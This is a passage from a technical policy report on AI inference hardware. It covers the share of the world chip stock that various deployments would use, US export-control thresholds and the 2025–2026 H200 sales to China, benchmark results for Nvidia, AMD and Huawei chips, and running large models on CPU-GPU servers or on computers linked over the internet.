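| Middle of 2026 | – | about 31 million |
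| End of 2026 | 40 million | about 49 million, extrapolated |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | about 120 million, extrapolated |

Sales have so far exceeded the forecast. The stock would have to grow only 2.2-fold a year from mid-2026 to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year before. If Dean's total counts only chips that are installed and running, this lead mostly disappears, because a one-quarter delay in installation would reduce 120 million to a little under 100 million.

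Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. Understanding AI reports that the five large American companies spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 118 percent more than a year earlier, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Dean assumed that worldwide spending on AI data centres would be $1 trillion that year. But companies can cancel orders, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in. Epoch AI also sees signs that sales growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant.

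### Deployments as shares of the stock

One instance of the example model uses 16 chips, less than a millionth of a stock of 20 million. The table compares this with larger deployments, using estimates from earlier sections.

| Deployment | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| One instance of the example model | 16 | 0.00008% |
| One instance of a model with 10 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 128 | 0.0006% |
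| 30,000 agents at 40 tokens a second | 2,600–7,000 | 0.01–0.04% |
| 12,500 instances of the example model | 200,000 | 1% |
| A million copies at ten times human thinking speed | 180,000–490,000 | 0.9–2.5% |
| Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 2.4% |
| OpenAI, all uses, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 8.7% |

Each share is about a third smaller when measured against the mid-2026 stock of 31 million H100e. If the stock reaches 100 million H100e, 1 percent of it would run 62,500 instances.

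An instance needs memory rather than FLOP/s, so these counts are accurate only if the chips have about as much memory per H100e as an H100 (80 GB). The most common new chips do, with about 74 GB per H100e for a GB200 and about 114 GB for a GB300. The 12,500 instances could run about 350,000 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each, and far more with shorter contexts.

A share of 1 percent is also smaller than the uncertainty in the total. The correction to Amazon's Trainium2 count alone was equivalent to 25,000 to 65,000 instances, so sales figures are too imprecise to detect a few hundred instances of a model. They can help answer much larger questions, such as whether a developer could run a million fast copies without taking most of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than enough chips for that.

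## Older and export-permitted accelerators

An operator who cannot get the newest chips may still have older ones, or ones weakened to satisfy US export rules. The H100e measure undervalues many of these chips for inference. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has only 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. But it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth than an H100, and at long contexts it can generate more tokens a second.

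### How US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, scores chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The 8-bit rate gives the same TPP because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

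The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 GB/s links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with 400 GB/s links. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

A year later the government tightened the rules to stop companies from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts. BIS dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Lighter controls apply to chips somewhat below those limits.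 The density test stops manufacturers from splitting a powerful processor into several small ones that each pass.

Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid even the lighter controls, which start at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9. The V100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2017, also falls below the limits, with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5.

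These tests did not cover memory, so the H20 could have more memory bandwidth than an H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. AMD disclosed that the requirement also applied to the MI308, its cut-down chip for China.

In January 2026, BIS (2026) loosened its controls on advanced chips. It had presumed that it would deny licences, but it now reviews applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed of all connections between the processor and its memory, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. AMD's MI325X falls under both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the bandwidth limit, at 8,000 GB/s. The limits apply to each chip, so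 they do not cap a buyer's total bandwidth, and two H200s together have more than one B200.

### Bandwidth and arithmetic compared

The table compares manufacturers' peak specifications, with link speeds summed over both directions. The last column is Erdil's ideal batch size for a dense model with 8-bit weights, b* = C ÷ (2 × B), where C is the chip's FLOP/s and B its memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-bit operations/s | TPP | Links | b* |
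|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 125 trillion (16-bit) | 2,000 | 300 GB/s | 69 |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 153 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 295 |
| Nvidia H800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 295 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 37 |
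| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 2,600 trillion | 20,800 | about 900 GB/s | 217 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 1,504 trillion | 12,032 | 784 GB/s | 235 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1,000 trillion | 8,000 | 2,000 GB/s | 125 |

The Ascend 910C consists of two identical processors in one package, each roughly equal to Huawei's earlier 910B. Huawei announced the 950DT in 2025 as a chip for decoding and training. It has less 8-bit arithmetic throughput than the 910C but more memory bandwidth, a change similar to the H20's.

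With a model that uses all its weights for each token, an H20 spends equal time reading weights from memory and doing arithmetic when it batches 37 requests, while an H100 needs about 300. The example model uses a twentieth of its weights for each token, so its ideal batch is about 740 requests on H20s and 5,900 on H100s. An H20 operator can make full use of the chips' arithmetic capacity with an eighth as many users as an H100 operator needs.

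This counts only the weights. When each copy also has a long cache to reread, even the H20 has more arithmetic capacity than it needs. With 100,000 tokens of context per copy, and a cluster so large that the weights add little reading, an H20 could produce up to 400 tokens a second using about 14 percent of its peak arithmetic. An H100 could produce up to 335 tokens a second.

The H20 loses its advantage when contexts are short. Arithmetic becomes its bottleneck below about 13,500 tokens of context, compared with 1,700 for the H100. At 4,000 tokens, the same calculation gives nearly 3,000 tokens a second for the H20 and 8,400 for the H100.

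The H20 is also slow at prefill. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens of context, and in each step the chips process 1,100 new tokens and write 1,000. At peak rates, an H20 needs 0.4 seconds for the input and 2.5 for the output, while an H100 needs about 0.06 and 3.0, so the totals are almost equal. If the chips have to reprocess all 100,000 tokens, the step takes 36 seconds on an H20 and 8 on an H100. The H20 is therefore a good chip for agents that reuse most of their input, or for operators who have other chips for prefill.

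### Chips needed for the example model

The next table gives the fewest chips that can hold the example model's weights, then the output of a more practical instance. It assumes 8-bit weights, 100,000 tokens of context per copy and full memory. The output figures are upper limits because they exclude communication and software overheads.

| Chip | Fewest chips, 8-bit | Fewest chips, 4-bit | Instance | Copies | Tokens/s for each copy | Tokens/s in total |
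|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 32 | 16 | 40 chips | 28 | 28 | 790 |
| A100 | 13 | 7 | 16 chips | 28 | 25 | 710 |
| H100, H800 | 13 | 7 | 16 chips | 28 | 42 | 1,200 |
| H20 | 11 | 6 | 16 chips | 53 | 42 | 2,200 |
| H200 | 8 | 4 | 16 chips | 125 | 34 | 4,300 |
| MI325X | 4 | 2 | 16 chips | 309 | 23 | 7,300 |
| Ascend 910C | 8 | 4 | 16 chips | 104 | 25 | 2,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 7 | 4 | 16 chips | 130 | 28 | 3,600 |

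Sixteen H20s produce nearly twice as much output as 16 H100s because the weights take up a terabyte in both cases, so the H20s' extra 256 GB of memory all goes to caches. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but produces 3.6 times as much output here. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, would run 28 copies, each writing text faster than most people can read.

### DeepSeek's service on H800s

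The best public record of a large model running on export-compliant chips comes from DeepSeek, which published a day of figures from its own service in early 2025. The service ran V3 and R1, which each have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the service received 608 billion input tokens in 24 hours, 342 billion of which were already cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user.

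The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. Each prefill server took in about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, and each decode server generated about 14,800, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. At those rates, the day's input would occupy 95 servers around the clock and the output 131, for a total of 226, which is consistent with the published average.

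DeepSeek's service wrote 1.9 million tokens a second on about 1,800 chips, so it was handling roughly 93,000 requests at once. At the same output per chip, 1,000 H800s would support about 27,000 copies at 40 tokens a second, more than twice the highest estimate in the earlier comparison of copies per 1,000 H100e. DeepSeek's contexts were short, averaging about 5,000 cached tokens, and its model needs a quarter less arithmetic per token than the example model. An operator serving agents with long histories would get far fewer copies from the same machines.

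The chips also did more arithmetic than the short contexts alone would suggest. Counting the 266 billion uncached input tokens and all the output, they averaged about 10 percent of their peak 8-bit FLOP/s over the day, in the middle of the 5 to 15 percent range that benchmarks support for this kind of model.

DeepSeek achieved this by spreading the model over many more chips than its weights require. The weights fit on nine H800s, but *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes decode instances of 144. Each chip held only two experts per layer, plus a copy of the expert that all tokens share. Some of the 256 experts were duplicated to fill the spare places. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek chose this layout because it greatly enlarges the batch and because each chip, with fewer experts to compute,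 reads less memory per pass. At 1,850 tokens a second per chip and about 50 milliseconds per token, an instance handled around 13,000 requests at once. The formula for the ideal batch gives about 5,350, and Pope had said that operators usually choose two or three times that number.

The H800's slower links did little to reduce its value for this kind of inference. The 144 chips span 18 servers, and traffic between servers uses a separate network that runs at about 50 GB/s per chip, far below even the H800's 400 GB/s. DeepSeek hid much of the communication delay by splitting each batch in two, so that the chips computed one half while the other half's data was in transit. In a controlled test, its H800s reached 2,325 tokens a second each, slightly more than the 2,172 that developers of the open-source program SGLang reported for H100s at a similar speed per user.

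### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei has responded to the export controls by connecting many chips that are each weaker than Nvidia's best. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, four of which contain only network switches. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the chips. They assigned 96 to prefill and 160 to decode. Each chip has two processors, so that each of the 320 decode processors held a single expert.

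| Chip | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 56 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's service | 4,026, excluding cached tokens | 1,850 | about 50 ms |

The Ascend 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's output in both prefill and decode. Zuo and colleagues emphasise that it produced more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic (in decode, 1.29 tokens a second per trillion FLOP/s, against 1.10 for the H100). This measure favours the 910C because memory bandwidth usually limits decode, and the 910C has 96 percent of the H100's bandwidth but only 76 percent of its peak arithmetic. The decode results for both chips are also partly simulated, because they assume that the model accepts 70 percent of the tokens it drafts in advance.

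When the operators required under 15 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens a second for each user, text reached each user 3.3 times as fast, but a chip's output fell 3.6-fold to 538 tokens a second.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports a later result of 2,400 tokens a second per chip, again at 50 milliseconds per token. The 144 chips in the test together generated 345,000 tokens a second. Running attention and the experts on separate chips, 384 in all, gave the same rate per chip.

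All these figures come from Huawei or its partners. They show that a Chinese chip can serve a large mixture-of-experts model about as fast as an H100 when the manufacturer's own engineers tune the software, but they are weaker evidence of the speed an ordinary customer would get.

### Tests on A100s, H200s and AMD chips

Patil's experiments on rented servers included A100s with 80 GB of memory. At full load, one A100 produced 31 to 53 percent as many tokens as an H100, depending on the model and number format. The A100s cost about half as much to rent, so the difference in cost per token was smaller:

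| Model and precision | H100, cost per million output tokens | A100, cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | $0.31 | $0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | $0.24 | $0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16-bit | $0.36 | $0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 16-bit, two chips | $0.87 | $0.87 |

These models are small enough for one or two chips. Memory capacity matters much more for larger models. At 50 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 tokens a second per H100, counting input and output, and its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 per H200. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, and the H200 has only 43 percent more memory bandwidth. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, too little for the model's 671 GB of 8-bit weights, while eight H200s can hold them. Having to spread the model across H100 servers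 probably explains much of the 13-fold difference. The difference shrinks at slower speeds per user, and the best results at any setting were 1,376 tokens a second per H100 and 2,965 per H200.

AMD's chips have better specifications than the H200 but did worse in SemiAnalysis' tests. The MI300X, which is nearly the same chip as the MI325X but with less memory, has 192 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison*, it produced 706 tokens a second at 23 tokens a second per user, and the H200 produced 2,532. Because the H200 has lower specifications, software is the most likely cause of this 3.6-fold gap. The upper limits calculated above for 16 MI325Xs are therefore much further from what the chips currently achieve than those for 16 H200s.

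### Where older chips fall short

The V100's main limitation is its small memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the example model needs at least 32 V100s, which have to exchange data in every layer. After storing the weights, those 32 would have only 24 GB left, enough for two copies with 100,000 tokens of context each.

Older chips run less efficiently when they lack newer number formats. A100s must emulate 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in software, so switching from 16 bits to 8 raised Patil's cost for Llama by 17 percent, while the same change on H100s cut it by 23 percent. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen still became 27 percent cheaper on A100s, presumably because it gains more from reading fewer bytes. The Ascend 910C also lacks the format, so Huawei's engineers used 8-bit integers instead. On 16 tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the integer version of DeepSeek-R1 scored at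 most 0.7 points below DeepSeek's own service and scored higher on five. An operator with enough engineering skill can therefore avoid most of this penalty.

Slow links hurt most when a model needs several chips. Patil's A100s communicated through PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer, instead of NVLink. Doubling Mixtral's chips from two to four raised output by only a third, so each token cost 50 percent more. With a second serving program, SGLang, two A100s stayed at about 647 tokens a second however many requests arrived. Patil blames PCIe, but the program vLLM reached 2,347 tokens a second on the same two-chip setup, so SGLang's use of the links must have been part of the problem.

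Energy use differs less between old and new chips in decoding than in prefill. At its rated 700 watts, an H100 uses about 2.1 joules to read a 10 GB cache once. An A100, rated at 400 watts, uses 2.0, a V100 3.3 and an H20 1.0. The gap is wider in prefill because arithmetic per watt has improved much faster than bandwidth per watt. At peak rates, a V100 uses about seven times as much energy as an H100 for each input token. These figures are for chips drawing their full rated power. They exclude the rest of the server, which adds more energy per unit of work with old chips because each chip does less work.

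Older accelerators eventually lose software support. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13 of CUDA, its programming toolkit, in 2025, so an operator has to stay on older versions or adapt new software without Nvidia's help. Support for non-Nvidia chips is incomplete. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, vLLM runs on them through a separate plug-in that rewrites large parts of the program. The plug-in has only some of the Nvidia version's features, and which ones depends on the release.

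Poor software tuning slows new models most, because engineers have to tune each serving program for each new design. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in performance on DeepSeek V4 within 26 days. An old or unusual chip that nobody tunes for may stay at its starting performance.

### What the United States allowed and what reached China

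As of early December 2026, US companies with a licence may sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, but Nvidia has stopped doing so. The policy allows sales of Nvidia's H200 and H20 but still bars the more powerful Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that H200 sales to China would be allowed, and BIS put this into effect with the January rule. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company may ship to China at most half as many chips as it ships to US customers for domestic use. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and buyers must follow export compliance procedures. Chips that pass through the United States on the way also incur a 25 percent tariff.

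Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that Reuters cites from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But in July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

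By then, the Chinese government was a bigger obstacle than the US government. It restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, and did not let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, until August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

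Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices of $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 110,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost $13 to 18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the reported sales unless Nvidia recorded most of those chips as sales in other periods or places. On 17 November, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

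Two days later a BIS rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in countries such as Singapore, where data centres could buy advanced chips without a licence. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies.

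The rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many H200s would run about 47 instances of the example model, or 5,900 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each. Because the limit is in TPP, it would allow far more inference on chips like the H20. About 5,070 H20s would fit under it, and they could run some 16,700 copies and generate more than three times as many tokens as the H200s. The rule may not count H20s at all, because they fall below the general thresholds.

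### Does permitting inference chips matter?

Supporters of sales argue that a ban mainly helps Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the January rule by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The performance of Huawei's chips supports part of this case. If a 910C does 90 percent of an H100's work on a large model, denying China the H100 cannot stop Chinese companies from running such models.

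Opponents reply that the number of chips matters as well as their quality. Some members of Congress and former officials want to limit the total computing power available to Chinese developers and the Chinese military. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about 60 percent to that total. By the calculation above, those H200s could run about 4.7 million copies of the example model with long contexts.

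Much of the disagreement depends on whether China can make enough chips itself. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China may not need them, or its government may be willing to accept a shortage now to build up its own industry. The behaviour of Chinese companies favours the second explanation, because companies with plenty of domestic chips would have little reason to care about the H200 licence conditions or the remote-access rule. Alibaba and ByteDance gave feedback on the licence conditions, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), and Tencent's president said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back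 in China".

The early export thresholds covered arithmetic speed and the links between chips, which are the main constraints in training, so Nvidia could sell a chip that was weak for training and strong for decoding. That was a reasonable compromise if the aim was to slow the development of new models, but it became less reasonable as developers began to get more of their models' ability from inference and to use it heavily to generate training data. A country with many chips like the H20 could run large numbers of agents even if it had to train its models elsewhere.

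Neither policy can prevent small-scale use. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the military had bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. A private instance of a model like the example needs only 16 H200s, and several Chinese developers publish the weights of models that size. Export limits can affect whether Chinese companies run hundreds of thousands of copies or millions, but no plausible limit on sales would stop them from running a few dozen.

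## Consumer machines, ordinary servers and computers linked over the internet

An operator can run a trillion-parameter model without data-centre accelerators by keeping the weights in a server's ordinary memory, next to its central processors (CPUs), and using one or two gaming GPUs for part of the work. This setup runs one or two copies at about half the speed of a typical commercial service. An operator can also spread the weights over many small machines connected by the internet, but each copy then runs far more slowly.

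### Weights in ordinary memory

Ordinary server memory costs about $3 per GB, compared with about $30 for the high-bandwidth memory on accelerators, according to *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). At those prices, enough memory for the example model's 8-bit weights costs $3,000 instead of $30,000.

The drawback is speed, because a gaming GPU reaches the server's memory through PCIe, which carries 31.5 GB/s in its fourth generation and about twice that in its fifth. Early systems used offloading, which keeps the weights in ordinary memory and copies them to the GPU as needed. With a dense model, the GPU needs every weight for every token. BLOOM, a dense model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, takes up 176 GB at 8 bits, so each token takes at least 5.6 seconds over fourth-generation PCIe. Borzunov,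 Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, give the equivalent rate, 0.18 tokens a second, as the theoretical best for this method.

Newer systems do part of the arithmetic on the CPU, whose memory already holds the weights it needs, so only small intermediate results cross PCIe. The GPU handles the parts of the model that every token uses, mainly attention, and holds the KV cache. The CPU computes the experts, which make up most of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1, the CPU handles 20.4 billion of the 37 billion active parameters.

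Mixture of experts makes this workable because the CPU reads only the experts that a token uses. The example model needs about 50 GB of weights per token at 8 bits, so a memory bandwidth of 500 GB/s allows at most 10 tokens a second. A dense model with a trillion parameters would produce at most one token every two seconds. The CPU's slow arithmetic matters little when it serves a single copy, because decoding then takes about two operations per byte read, and Wang and colleagues estimate that current CPUs can do around 50.

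### What one server achieves

Wang and colleagues tested a server with two AMD EPYC 9355 processors and two Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming GPUs with 32 GB each. It had 1.15 TB of ordinary memory in 24 channels, with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s. The table gives the server's speed for one copy with a short context. KTransformers and ik_llama.cpp are open-source programs that also divide the work between CPU and GPU.

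| Model | Weights | Software | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 8-bit | Wang and colleagues | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 8-bit | Wang and colleagues | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4-bit | Wang and colleagues | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4-bit | KTransformers | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4-bit | ik_llama.cpp | 14 |

The models lose little quality on the server, because it runs the 8-bit weights as the developers published them. On two knowledge tests, Kimi K2 and a DeepSeek model running on it scored at most 1.2 points below the developers' own results. Speed also drops only moderately as the context grows. DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits produced about 20 tokens a second with 32,000 tokens of context, and the 4-bit version slowed from 28 tokens a second to 19 with 128,000.

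Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and the example model has 50 billion, so the example model would run at roughly 14 tokens a second on this server if the time per token grows in proportion to the number of active parameters.

The main parts of such a server cost around $15,000, less than Epoch AI's estimated price for one H100. This assumes list prices of about $2,000 for each GPU and $3,700 for each processor, plus $3,500 for the memory at Wang and colleagues' price. The memory cost is the least certain because memory prices change quickly.

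The server makes sense only for an operator who needs a few copies. Each additional request uses different experts, so the CPU has to read more weights. The server generated 21.5 tokens a second for one request, 33.6 for two (about 17 each) and about 35 for six (about 6 each). Sixteen H100s would cost 25 to 30 times as much, but with 32,000 tokens of context per copy, they could generate up to about 100 times as many tokens. The server's 35 tokens a second come to 3 million a day. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks, that matches the daily software work of 0.4 to 4 people.

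### Reading long inputs on one server

CPUs are slow at prefill because it takes much more arithmetic per byte read than generating output does. KTransformers processes short inputs at around 500 tokens a second using special matrix units on Intel CPUs. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would take about 100 seconds to process an input of 32,000 tokens.

For inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues therefore return to the older method and copy the weights to the GPUs. Three program threads work at once. One loads the next group of experts, one computes with the current group, and one frees the previous group's memory. Copying DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB over one fifth-generation PCIe link takes about 11 seconds however long the input is, so the copying time per token falls as the input grows. One GPU reached 1,200 tokens a second, and two reached 1,800.

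At the higher rate, 100,000 tokens would take 56 seconds to read. An agent avoids most of this wait if the server keeps the agent's cache. For a step with 1,100 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, reading the input at 500 tokens a second would take about two seconds, and writing the output at 20 tokens a second would take 50 seconds. An H100 at its peak rates takes about three seconds for the same step.

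In October 2026, *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* described a system that chooses whether to run each expert on the CPU or copy it to the GPU. It compares the time the CPU would take with the time the GPU would take, including copying, and picks the faster option. An expert that many tokens need goes to the GPU, while one that only a few tokens need usually stays on the CPU. The system beat the alternatives at every GPU memory size tested, so the approach also suits cheaper GPUs.

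### Smaller servers and desktop machines

Wang and colleagues expect decoding speed to change roughly in proportion to memory bandwidth. On that basis, a server with one processor and 12 memory channels would run Kimi K2 at about 11 tokens a second. An ordinary desktop PC has two channels, which provide about 100 GB/s. That would limit the example model to 2 tokens a second at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits. Few such PCs can hold even the 4-bit weights.

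Some desktop machines have unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share, so weights don't have to cross PCIe. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB of unified memory and 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth for about $9,500. The example model's 4-bit weights take 0.56 to 0.59 TB with overheads, which is slightly too much for one of these machines, but two could hold them with half the layers on each.

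Generating each token with the example model requires reading 25 GB of 4-bit weights, so the two desktops could produce at most about 33 tokens a second for one copy. On the server, Kimi K2 reached 58 percent of the maximum calculated the same way. At that ratio, the two desktops would produce about 19 tokens a second. They would cost more than the server. They would also read long inputs more slowly, because their GPUs do arithmetic much more slowly than an RTX 5090.

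### Splitting a model into stages over the internet

An operator with no single machine large enough to hold the model can use pipeline parallelism, as Cerebras does between its wafers. Each machine holds a block of consecutive layers and sends its result to the next, until the last one produces a token. Splitting every matrix across machines would be too slow over the internet, because the machines would have to exchange data about four times per layer. For a model with 60 layers, that is 240 exchanges per token, which would take at least 12 seconds with a delay of 50 milliseconds each.

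Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, model the time for each transfer as a fixed delay plus the time to send the data:

time per hop = network delay + copies × data per token ÷ link speed

Running one copy across linked computers requires sending little data between them. A model as wide as DeepSeek-V3 passes on 7,168 numbers per token at each hop, or 14 KB at 16 bits per number. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speeds at about 60 megabits a second (Mbit/s), so each transfer takes about 2 milliseconds. Network delay usually matters far more, because each token has to complete every hop before the model can start the next token. Ten hops of 50 milliseconds limit one copy to 2 tokens a second, even if the computation takes no time.

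The table gives this limit for other chains, counting the hop that returns each new token to the first machine. The example model needs at least 16 gaming GPUs with 32 GB each to hold its 4-bit weights, or 32 of them to hold its 8-bit weights.

| Machines in the chain | 10 ms per hop | 50 ms per hop | 100 ms per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers with eight H100s each | 50 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s |
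| 10 machines | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 machines with one gaming GPU each | 6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 32 machines with one gaming GPU each | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so distance sets a minimum delay, but the route often matters more. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two rental providers whose GPUs were in Texas. One sent all traffic through Virginia, so the round trip took 200 to 400 milliseconds and the split model produced 1.2 tokens a second. With the other, the round trip took 80 to 100 milliseconds and the model produced 11 to 17 tokens a second.

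### Many slow copies in one chain

While one copy's data is travelling, the machines can work on other copies, so a chain can produce far more tokens in total than one copy receives. At 14 KB per token, a home connection with 60 Mbit/s of upload could carry about 520 tokens a second for all copies together.

A long chain has enough memory to reach this total only if contexts are short. In the 32-machine chain with 50-millisecond hops, each copy runs at 0.6 tokens a second, so using the full connection would take more than 800 copies. With 100,000 tokens of context each, their caches would need over 8 TB, about eight times as much as the weights. With 1,000 tokens each, they would need about 80 GB.

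Such a chain suits work that an operator can divide into short, independent pieces, such as summarising a large collection of documents. But agents need long contexts and long sequences of steps. At 0.6 tokens a second, an agent would take almost two days to write 100,000 tokens. The server that Wang and colleagues tested would take about an hour and a quarter at the speed it ran Kimi K2.

### Petals, 2022 to 2023

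The best-known early system for running a large model on computers linked over the internet is Petals, which let volunteers each host some of the model's layers. Borzunov et al. (2022) reported that it ran BLOOM on consumer GPUs at about one token a second. A 2023 study tested the system more thoroughly.

| Model | Machines | Network | Tokens/s for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | 3 with a T4 GPU | Round trip under 5 ms | 2.3 |
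| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | 3 with a T4 GPU | Round trip of 100 ms | 1.6 |
| BLOOM, 8-bit | 10 with an RTX 3090 | Under 5 ms, one user | 1.7 |
| BLOOM, 8-bit | 10 with an RTX 3090 | 100 ms, ten users | 0.3 |
| BLOOM, 8-bit | 14 with mixed GPUs | Europe and North America | 0.8 |

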